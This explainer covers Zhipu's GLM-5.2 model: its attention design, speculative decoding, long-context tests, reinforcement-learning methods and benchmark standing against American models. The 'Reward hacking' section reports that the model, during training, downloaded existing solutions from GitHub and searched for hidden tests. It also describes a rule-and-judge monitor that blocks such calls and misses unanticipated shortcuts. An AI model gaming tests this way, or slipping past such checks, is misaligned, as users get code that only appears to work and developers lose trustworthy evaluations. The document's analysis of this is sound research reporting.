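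Reducing the arithmetic speeds up the model by a smaller factor, because chips also spend time moving data. On the 30B model with 200,000 tokens of context, Bai and colleagues found that keeping a quarter of the indexers cut the time to read the prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised the writing speed from 58 to 86 tokens per second. For GLM-5, they reported speedups of at least 1.3 times beyond 100,000 tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer*, by Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026) from the American AI company Writer, reported smaller gains for GLM-5 on eight Nvidia H200 chips handling one request at a time. With 195,000 tokens of context, the model wrote 18% faster when a quarter of the indexers were kept and only 24% faster when nearly all were removed.

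### Drafting several tokens at once

GLM-5.2 also saves time when generating text. A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers, and on each pass the chip fetches billions of parameters from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one.

In speculative decoding, a small drafting layer guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and continues from there. Bad guesses waste time but don't make the text worse, because the main model makes the final choice of every token.

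The drafting layer comes from multi-token prediction, a training method in which a model learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. DeepSeek trained one such layer in its V3 model to make a single guess, but had it make two in a row when the model was running. The main model rejected more of the second guesses because the layer hadn't been trained to guess that far ahead. For GLM-5, Zhipu trained three drafting steps that share one set of parameters, so the layer learns to produce longer drafts without taking up more memory. On Zhipu's own prompts, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens per draft, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

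GLM-5.2 changes the drafting layer further. As Raschka describes it, the first drafting step selects the tokens to attend to, and the later steps reuse that selection along with the results stored for earlier tokens. Zhipu also changed what the layer learns to do. With a method called rejection sampling, the chance that a guess survives depends on how closely the drafting layer's probabilities $q$ match the main model's probabilities $p$:

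$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p, q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the main model gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, while the drafting layer gives each 50%. The distance is 0.2, and the main model accepts the drafting layer's guess 80% of the time. Zhipu trained GLM-5.2's drafting layer to reduce this distance over the whole draft. This directly increases how many guesses the main model accepts, which makes drafting faster, whereas the usual training objective does so only indirectly.

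Zhipu tested the changes in an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a design to see what they contribute. Together, they raised the average accepted length by 20%, from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens. If that count includes the token supplied by the main model, as such counts usually do, a 1,000-token answer takes about 183 passes instead of 219. Zhipu added the changes one on top of another, so the result doesn't show how much each would achieve alone. The 5.47 figure can't be compared with GLM-5's 2.76, because draft length and the prompts affect the count.

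Sharing a selection seems to be safe in this part of the model. When Zan and colleagues let three drafting steps share one selection in their own model, the accepted length was 3.11 tokens, compared with 3.15 with full attention.

### The memory still grows

A model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. Recomputing them every time would be far too slow, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Sparse attention does not shrink this cache, because a token that the indexer skips now may be among the top 2,048 for the next token.

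GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 store keys and values together in compressed form. GLM-5 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 in another design that Zhipu tested. If GLM-5.2 uses the same size, its 78 layers need about 45,000 numbers per token. A single request of a million tokens then takes up about 47 gigabytes at one byte per number, or twice that at two bytes.

IndexShare removes the indexer from 57 layers, and each indexer would also store 128 numbers per token. By the same kind of estimate, removing them reduces total storage by about 13%, while the arithmetic falls by nearly two thirds.

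Memory limits how many people a server can handle at once. The eight chips Dilbaz and colleagues used had room for six simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens, but only two of 195,000. A server set up like theirs could not have held a single request of a million tokens. Operators can fit longer requests by splitting the cache between chips or moving parts of it to slower memory, but both take extra hardware or time.

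Some newer models also share the stored keys and values between layers. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan et al., 2026) mentions that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can reuse both a cache and the latest selection. GLM-5.3 made no such change and still shares indexers the same way as GLM-5.2, according to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Can four layers really share one selection?

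Later papers found less agreement between neighbouring layers than Bai and colleagues did. Dilbaz and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.26 in GLM-5, counting the tokens that both layers selected as a fraction of those that either selected. Converted to the measure in *IndexCache*, this means neighbouring layers shared about 41% of their selections, far below 70%. Zan and colleagues found 57% in a Meituan model. The models and texts differ, so these results don't refute the earlier ones, but they make the 70% figure look less general.

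A layer can reuse its neighbour's list even when the two layers' own lists overlap little. In the Meituan model, a layer that did this still reached 93% of the tokens it would have attended to, weighted by their importance, because the lists differed mainly on less important tokens.

The accuracy results are more worrying. Zan and colleagues trained versions of a 69-billion-parameter model in which each selection of tokens served one, two or four layers, and asked each version to find a particular line in a long text. Sharing made little difference up to 32,000 tokens. Beyond that, the version with groups of four layers fell behind, and the gap widened with length. At 128,000 tokens it found the line 82% of the time, against 96% for groups of two. Letting each token attend to 4,096 others instead of 2,048 didn't fix the problem on long texts. The difference barely showed in the training loss,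 the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who watched only that would have missed it. Meituan chose groups of two.

Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5 with each group of four layers using one selection, without retraining the model. The RULER score hardly changed up to 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it dropped from 96.7 to 90.2. When the layers shared a compressed set of keys but each still made its own selection, the score was 96.8. This suggests that the drop came from making four layers use the same selection, rather than from sharing in general.

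Dilbaz and colleagues got more reassuring results. GLM-5 stayed within about 3% of its normal scores when they kept half or a quarter of its indexers. Its scores collapsed when they kept only one in sixteen, and it failed every attempt to find a number hidden in a long text. But their test was apparently gentler, because layers reused other layers' selections only while the model was writing, not while it was reading the prompt.

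None of these groups tested GLM-5.2. The loss that Wang and colleagues found probably overstates the problem for GLM-5.2, because they did not retrain GLM-5, whereas Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 to work with shared selections. The Meituan result is harder to dismiss, because that model was also trained to share selections and still lost accuracy in groups of four. Zan and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and context length may explain why Bai and colleagues saw no such loss. If the accuracy gap also widens with context length in GLM-5.2, it would be largest in the part of the window that GLM-5.1 didn't have.

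### Does it work at a million tokens?

Zhipu presents GLM-5.2 as dependable across its full million-token context, but there appears to be no independent test of the model anywhere near that length. AA-LCR, the long-document test in Artificial Analysis' index, uses document sets of around 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the window. Long coding tasks such as those in SWE-Marathon may not test the full window either, because an agent's software can summarise or drop old material before the window fills up.

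*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a paper on answering questions from long documents, includes GLM-5.2. One set of its scores ranges from 62.5% to 93.75%, depending on the conditions. All are multiples of 6.25, which suggests that each condition had 16 questions. If so, a single answer would move a score by about six points, so the paper is weak evidence of how dependable the model is.

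*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, but it did not include GLM-5.2. The test gave 30 models texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and separated three abilities that a long context requires. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out the current state after many changes, such as which cup a ball is under after a long series of swaps, or what a file contains after dozens of edits. Pattern learning means predicting from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from their earlier games.

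Even the strongest closed models often did no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking cups, coins and market orders, though they found facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens. The best open-weight models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens, but on the other two abilities they scored close to or below simple strategies. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve the tracking tasks. The test is therefore harsher than everyday use, where a coding agent could write code.

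These results make it risky to infer much from a model's success at finding a hidden sentence, the most common long-context test. A coding agent that has changed the same file forty times needs to know what the file contains now, and recalling every edit perfectly doesn't guarantee that. Yen and colleagues have also published a million-token version of their tasks but ran no model on it. Anyone with enough hardware could try it on GLM-5.2.

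## How was GLM-5.2 trained for long coding tasks?

Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 for long coding tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained towards behaviour that earns reward. The usual method compares several attempts at each task. Zhipu instead used single attempts and had a second model, called a critic, judge them. In experiments on a much smaller model, this worked better than comparing attempts, but most of the gain came from a safeguard that works with either method.

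### Pre-training, and what Zhipu has not published

The paper *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5's base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. About 27 trillion came from web pages, code, and mathematical and scientific writing. Over the remaining 1.5 trillion or so, Zhipu lengthened the texts in steps, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and finally 200,000. The last step used only 50 billion tokens and also improved the model's results on texts under 128,000 tokens.

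Zhipu selected the training text carefully. It trained one classifier to find useful facts in web pages of middling quality, and others to pick good code in less common languages such as Scala and Lua. It used language models to score mathematical and scientific documents for educational value. The data most relevant to coding agents is probably a set of about 10 million pairs from software projects. Each pair combines an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature, with a pull request, the code change that someone proposed in response. Zhipu added the related files so the model could learn how programmers resolve issues.

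The GLM-5 report doesn't say how much of the text came from each kind of source. Zhipu has published much less about GLM-5.2. Its repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, refers readers to a blog post and the GLM-5 report. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5 and came out four months later, so Zhipu probably trained the existing model further instead of starting again with 28.5 trillion tokens. Zhipu doesn't seem to have published how much text any further training used, what that text was, or how much computing it took.

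### How a model learns from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can grade. For GLM-5, Zhipu built more than 10,000 of them from real issues in thousands of software projects, covering nine programming languages. Each task has tests that fail until someone fixes the problem, and others that already pass and should keep passing. The reward is usually 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it doesn't.

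That number means little by itself, because succeeding at an easy task is unremarkable. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than expected. The most popular way to compute it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

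If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

GRPO is popular because it needs no critic, which would take up about as much memory as the model itself. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on agent tasks with a similar group-based method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

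### Why long tasks are a poor fit for groups

Suppose seven attempts at a task take ten minutes each and the eighth takes three hours. GRPO can't compute the mean score until the eighth one ends. Zhipu had already partly solved this problem for GLM-5 by making training asynchronous, so that some chips generate attempts continuously while others train on whatever is ready. This keeps the chips busy, but the seven short attempts still have to wait for the long one. By then the model has changed, so it learns from choices that an older version made. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this delay makes training unstable. The paper comes from Tsinghua University, and its two lead authors did the work as interns at Zhipu.

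Training on groups of attempts is also harder when the computer environment in which a coding agent works crashes for reasons unrelated to the model. When that happened while training GLM-5, Zhipu replaced the affected attempts with copies of usable ones from the same group, or dropped the whole group if no more than half of its attempts were usable.

Another difficulty is that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent fixes a bug after 200 tool calls, some of those calls were probably bad, and GRPO makes them more likely too.

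Long attempts may also outgrow the context window. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a model to continue past that limit. When the model has fewer than 10,240 tokens of space left, it writes a summary of its progress, then continues from that summary and its last two steps. This splits an attempt into pieces, and every piece after the first starts from a different summary. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Zhipu dropped GRPO because the team couldn't easily average attempts split this way.

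*Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training search agents, does however use a group method on divided attempts. It adjusts the weights so that an attempt split into more pieces doesn't count for more. The waiting time is a stronger argument against group methods than the splitting is.

### Single attempts and a critic

Hou and colleagues propose single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which uses one attempt per task and trains the model on that attempt as soon as it ends. Their paper and *CompactionRL* each state that Zhipu used the paper's method to train GLM-5.2.

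SAO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that relies on a critic. The critic reads the attempt so far and estimates the final reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the chance of success. Let $V(s_t)$ be its estimate just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward at that token, which is zero until the end. The advantage is then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

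The term $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. If the agent finds the faulty function and its estimated chance of success rises from 30% to 50%, the changes add up to +0.2. If it then breaks something and the chance falls to 20%, these later changes add up to −0.3. Training can therefore encourage some steps and discourage others within the same attempt.

The advantage adds up all later changes, giving less weight to distant ones. The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1, so $\lambda$ determines how quickly the weight falls. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, a change 1,000 tokens later has a weight of 0.00004, and the outcome of a long task would hardly affect the early steps directly. SAO adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the attempt:

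$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,L}$$

The last change then has a weight of about $e^{-1/1.5}$, or 51%, for the first token, however long the attempt is.

SAO skips tokens that tools add to an agent's context, such as error messages. SAO compares the critic's estimate at the end of one action with its estimate at the start of the next.

#### Dropping tokens that have drifted

Even single attempts can be out of date, because the model may change several times during a three-hour task. SAO therefore stores the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote it. Before training, it divides the current probability by the stored one:

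$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the ratio is outside a set range, SAO ignores the token. The range was 0.2 to 4 in the coding experiments and 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics ones. A token whose probability rises from 10% to 50% has a ratio of 5, so SAO would ignore it in coding but keep it in mathematics.

Ordinary PPO also has limits, but they only stop an update from pushing a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. SAO drops the token whichever way the update would push it. Zhipu had already used this masking with groups of attempts in GLM-5, so only the single attempts and the critic were new in GLM-5.2.

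#### Training the critic

A poor critic gives misleading advantages and can make the model worse. Hou and colleagues therefore train the critic before reinforcement learning begins. They found that using much more data for this helped, but they don't say how much they used. They also update the critic twice for every update of the model, so that it keeps up, and freeze its attention layers because they traced most of the instability in its training to them.

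*CompactionRL* also has to assign credit across the pieces of a divided attempt. Training handles the pieces separately, so without a correction it would treat the final result as if it came right at the end of each piece, and early pieces would get too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages in each piece by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. They chose this approximation because an exact calculation would prevent the chips from processing the pieces in parallel.

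The summaries share the final reward of the attempt and are not rewarded separately, so the model should learn to keep whatever information helps it finish the task. *RECAP* (2026) argues that the final result is a poor measure of any one summary, because so much happens after it is written, and proposes an additional training signal for each summary.

### What the experiments found

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. For mathematics, they first used worked examples from an OpenAI open-weight model to teach the model to use Python, then trained it further with each method. Each training batch had 128 attempts, one at each of 128 tasks or, for GRPO, eight at each of 16 tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition-style problems.

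| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores in the table are from shortly before that. SAO stayed stable for about 1,000 steps, and GRPO was also stable once it had the masking. An existing method called VAPO, which has a critic but not the masking, collapsed after about 90 steps. The masking therefore seems to have prevented the collapse. It also accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO, for example 9.3 of the 13.1 points on AIME 2025. The single attempts and the critic added about four points on each test, and SAO pulled ahead only after about 400 steps.

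How Hou and colleagues trained the critic mattered about as much. Updating the critic once per step instead of twice lowered the BeyondAIME score from 74.8 to 69.8. Training the whole critic, including its attention layers, lowered the AIME 2025 score from 97.3 to 90.6 but barely changed the BeyondAIME score.

The coding test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model solved 23.0% of them before training, 27.0% after GRPO with masking and 29.8% after SAO. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 problems, some of which may be chance, because the paper averages several runs for the mathematics tests but mentions no repeats for this one. This result is the most relevant to GLM-5.2, but it is weaker than the mathematics results.

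Li and colleagues have better evidence for coding. They trained two of Zhipu's smaller models to write summaries and solve tasks together, and compared them with the untrained models, which could also summarise:

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified (200 problems) | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified (200 problems) | 50.5% | 56.0% |
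| GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 20.2% |

Good summaries help the coding model solve more problems. With GLM-4.7-Flash doing all the coding, the share of problems solved ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

The largest model in these experiments had 106 billion parameters, a seventh of GLM-5.2's size. Neither paper compares GLM-5.2 with a version trained in groups, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement over GLM-5.1 came from the new method.

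### Is the critic worth the trouble?

Papers from August to November 2026 mostly treat waiting for groups as wasteful, but they differ on whether a critic is the best replacement and how to train one.

Zhipu hasn't released its pre-trained critic, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese online retailer JD.com tried SAO without one in *Li2SAO*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps and tested it on three years of AIME problems. When the model answered in one go, GRPO led SAO by 11.1 points at step 200 and by 1.7 at the end. When the model could use Python over several turns, SAO trailed GRPO by 6.0 points at step 100 but finished 1.4 points ahead.

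The slow start came from the critic, whose early estimates were worse than guessing the average reward every time. Bai, Wang and colleagues got better results by starting with groups of attempts and switching to single attempts once the critic was reliable. This approach scored 2.8 points higher than GRPO on the tasks with Python and 3.4 points higher on those without. Their results support using a critic for agent tasks, which have many separate steps to give credit for, but the advantage over GRPO was small.

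*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at NVIDIA, uses no critic. It also uses a single attempt per task, but compares each reward with the average for the whole batch, which contains attempts at many different tasks. Hou and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut, comparing each reward with the average of the last eight for the same task, but the resulting model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the untrained model. Hu and colleagues say that a batch average works if each attempt counts equally, whatever its length; otherwise, long failures dominate the training and the model's answers keep getting longer. With attempts weighted equally, training remained stable for 6,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the Qwen model that Hou and colleagues used, the method scored 67.1% on three tests with Python, compared with 60.3% for GRPO.

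Hu and colleagues also question SAO's masking. A dropped token has already influenced everything the model wrote after it, so they drop the whole attempt if it has drifted too far on average. In one comparison, masking single tokens worked well for a while, but training had collapsed by step 1,237. Dropping whole attempts was still stable at step 2,160. SAO's runs lasted only about 1,000 steps, so a later collapse can't be ruled out. But the comparison didn't test SAO itself, because it had no critic and its limit was so strict that it would drop a token whose probability had gone from 50% to 53%, which SAO would keep.

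Hu and colleagues accept that a critic may be better at working out which steps of a long task helped. Nobody seems to have compared their method with SAO and a well-trained critic on long coding tasks. Such a comparison would settle the question for a model like GLM-5.2.

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a running record of how often the model succeeds at each task. This takes little compute, but the same tasks have to come up repeatedly, and the paper tests no model larger than 2 billion parameters.

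Other researchers keep the critic and try to make it more reliable or cheaper:

- Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that an ordinary critic can predict a chance of success above 100% or below zero. Restricting it to possible values made training more stable. Their full method matched or beat a group method on mathematics with one attempt per problem. They also train the critic on final results instead of its own later estimates, which SAO already does.
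- Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, looked at attempts that run out of space before they finish. If developers leave these out of all training, the model can run out of space more and more often while its average reward on finished attempts keeps rising. They keep the unfinished attempts in the critic's training.
- *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a terminal, trains the critic for one pass through a set of tasks before the model itself starts learning, much as SAO does.
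- Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, have one model both act and estimate its chance of success. This used 24.8% less memory at its peak than PPO with a separate critic and succeeded about as often. They tested it on simulated household and shopping tasks, which are much shorter than a large programming job.

### The slime framework and the merging of expert models

Zhipu runs its reinforcement learning on slime, an open-source framework. A central program assigns tasks and balances the mix of task types. Servers run the model on these tasks, and during GLM-5's training they ran more than 1,000 attempts at once. When enough attempts have finished, a separate set of chips trains the model on them and periodically sends the updated parameters back to the servers. If a server stops responding, slime removes it and sends its work elsewhere.

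Zhipu records the exact tokens as the model writes them, so that the masking uses the right probability for each token. If servers returned an attempt as plain text, converting it back into tokens would sometimes split words differently, and the stored probabilities would then belong to the wrong tokens. For GLM-5, Zhipu also discarded attempts that began under too old a version of the model. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, Zhipu's system for training agents stores the KV cache in 8-bit numbers.

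Training a model for one kind of task can make it worse at another. Zhipu says it merged more than ten expert models into one for GLM-5.2 in about two days. These experts are complete models with different strengths, unlike the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model.

Zhipu probably used a version of a method from the GLM-5 report, called on-policy distillation. The model that is to combine all the skills, called the student, writes an answer, and an expert that is good at that kind of task, called the teacher, scores every token:

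$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the advantage is $\log 2$, or about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does, the advantage is negative.

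This can be fast because the student gets feedback on every token and doesn't need a group of answers or a critic. GLM-5 used one answer per task in this stage, with batches of 1,024. The two days presumably don't include training the experts, which would take much longer. GLM-5's teachers were earlier versions of the same model, so this differs from distilling a competitor's model.

### Reward hacking

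A model can also earn its reward without doing the task, for example by finding the hidden answers. This is called reward hacking. Zhipu says GLM-5.2 showed more potential reward hacking during training than GLM-5.1. According to The Decoder, it downloaded existing solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub and searched the computer for the hidden tests. If such attempts earn a reward, the model learns to look for answers instead of programming. It might then give users code that passes their tests but doesn't work properly.

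GLM-5.2 is better than GLM-5.1 at using a terminal, so the increase may mean that it found more of the available shortcuts rather than that it was more inclined to cheat. Zhipu had tried to remove shortcuts from some of GLM-5's tasks by having an agent check each terminal task for ways around it, but this evidently didn't solve the problem.

For GLM-5.2, Zhipu added a check that runs during each attempt. Simple rules flag suspicious tool calls, and a language model then assesses whether each flagged call is a shortcut. If it is, the system blocks the call but lets the attempt continue. The rules take little enough compute to run on every call, and the language model can distinguish a copied solution from something like an ordinary download of a software library. Letting the attempt continue preserves the work already done, and the model being trained can still earn the reward by solving the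 task without the shortcut.

The judge only reviews what the rules flag, so a shortcut that nobody anticipated can get through. Unless Zhipu also lowers the reward when it blocks a call, training teaches the model that the shortcut doesn't help, but does little to discourage further attempts.

Zhipu has explained how the check works but doesn't seem to have published measurements of its effect, such as how many shortcuts the rules miss, how often the judge blocks a legitimate call, or whether the model tried fewer shortcuts as training went on. A more useful measurement would be how often GLM-5.2 takes shortcuts without the check, since people who download the model run it without Zhipu's training system. Because the weights are public, outside researchers could test this by leaving the answers to some programming tasks where the model can find them and counting how often it uses them.

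## How far behind the strongest American models was GLM-5.2?

GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind the best American models in overall capability, according to the US testing body CAISI. Epoch AI's broad index gives a similar lag, while two rankings that emphasise practical work put it about two to three and a half months behind. On a private programming test, though, it did far worse than Zhipu's own results suggest. GLM-5.3 came closer to the American models in August, but Zhipu had published no scores for GLM-5.4 when that model appeared in November.

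### How CAISI tested the model

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers rather than through Zhipu's API. It used the 8-bit version, which is apparently what Zhipu serves to customers, with Zhipu's recommended settings and maximum reasoning effort. To check for mistakes in the set-up, CAISI repeated two of Zhipu's tests. On one, GPQA Diamond, it measured 91.4%, compared with the 91.2% Zhipu had reported.

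CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions without the extra filters that normally block some requests, so their scores may be higher than customers would get.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, programming) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
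| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

PortBench is CAISI's own test. The model gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes.

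CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because it estimates the difficulties too, the method can compare models that were given different sets of tests. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. From its descriptions, five of the benchmarks seem to test science and knowledge, four cyber skills, three programming and three mathematics.

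CAISI reports ability on the same scale as an Elo rating, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points higher should solve it 64% of the time, and a model 400 points higher 91% of the time.

On this scale GLM-5.2 came out level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2's weights went online.

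Zhipu had made a stronger claim about coding, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI quoted this claim and replied that GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6, released in February, on PortBench.

### Why was the gap so wide on PortBench?

GPT-5.5 scored 36 points higher than GLM-5.2 on PortBench, but only one or two points higher on each mathematics test. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions during training. The mathematics problems, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified are all public, whereas no developer could have trained on PortBench because it isn't public.

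The results only partly fit this explanation. Percentages are hard to compare when one test is much easier than another, but converting them into odds helps. If the scores are treated as success rates, GLM-5.2's odds of success on PortBench were 41.7 to 58.3 and Opus 4.8's were 60.7 to 39.3, or 2.2 times as high. Opus 4.8's odds were also 2.2 times as high on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.2 therefore did no better relative to Opus 4.8 on the public test, though Opus 4.8 may have seen the questions too.

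GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 depends heavily on the task. Its odds of success were five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench but only 1.4 times on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could explain the difference, but GPT-5.5 also did much better than Opus 4.8 on PortBench and worse on SWE-bench Verified, so it may be unusually good at rewriting programs. The PortBench gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 is the largest in the table, so quoting it alone would be selective.

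The mathematics tests are less useful for comparing the models because all of them get nearly everything right. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in CAISI's comparison, had the highest PortBench score, 80.1, but the lowest on SMT 2025, 95.0. Standard errors on SMT 2025 are about one point for most models, so the order there is mostly chance and is no longer a useful measure of models this strong.

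The mathematics scores also depended on the prompt. CAISI used one from Zhipu to ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than between any two models in the table.

For programming, the token budget may matter more. CAISI gave each model a million weighted tokens per PortBench task. An output token counted in full, each distinct input token counted as 0.23, and every token the model read, including repeats, counted as another 0.02. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, saw a million distinct ones and read 20 million in total would have used 930,000 of its million:

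$$300{,}000 + 0.23 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.02 \times 20{,}000{,}000 = 930{,}000$$

GLM-5.2 tends to write more than its American rivals for the same task, so a fixed token budget could have cut off some of its attempts. Zhipu's own long coding tests had looser limits. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* mentions one that allowed up to 2,000 turns and six hours. CAISI did not publish how often GLM-5.2 ran out of tokens, so it is hard to know how much a larger budget would have helped. Still, a budget is realistic because customers pay by the token.

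PortBench also casts doubt on the size of GLM-5.2's lead over the other open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8, slightly higher than GLM-5.2. The margin of error is about five points for each, so they were level, even though GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI still considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, though its coding category included cyber tasks.

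### What other independent tests found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. CAISI's simpler version estimates only difficulty.

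Epoch gave GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7 and GPT-5.2 a score of 153.8, so the two organisations agree closely. They use some of the same tests, including GPQA Diamond, which makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, also scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, with 153.4, which puts GLM-5.2 almost seven months behind. Opus 4.8 (158.3), GPT-5.5 (158.6) and Claude Fable 5 (161.0) were well ahead.

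Epoch's confidence interval for GLM-5.2's score runs from 149.0 to 159.7, which includes the central estimates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical work, found a much smaller gap. Its *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) placed the model just behind Opus 4.7, which was two months old. GLM-5.2 scored 65.0% on the index, ranking fifth of 30 models. Its rankings on the company's other tests varied widely, from third of 60 to 72nd of 122.

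GLM-5.2 tied with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' index, which implies a lag of 3.4 months, since GPT-5.4 was released on 5 March. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AISI, puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

| Measure | American model at a similar level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both slightly ahead | 6 to 7 months |
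| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index v4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Vals Index | Claude Opus 4.7, slightly ahead | A little over 2 months |

All of these lags measure how long ago American models reached the same level. As scaling01 points out, this is different from how long the follower will need to reach the level of today's leader, which depends on how fast the follower improves from here.

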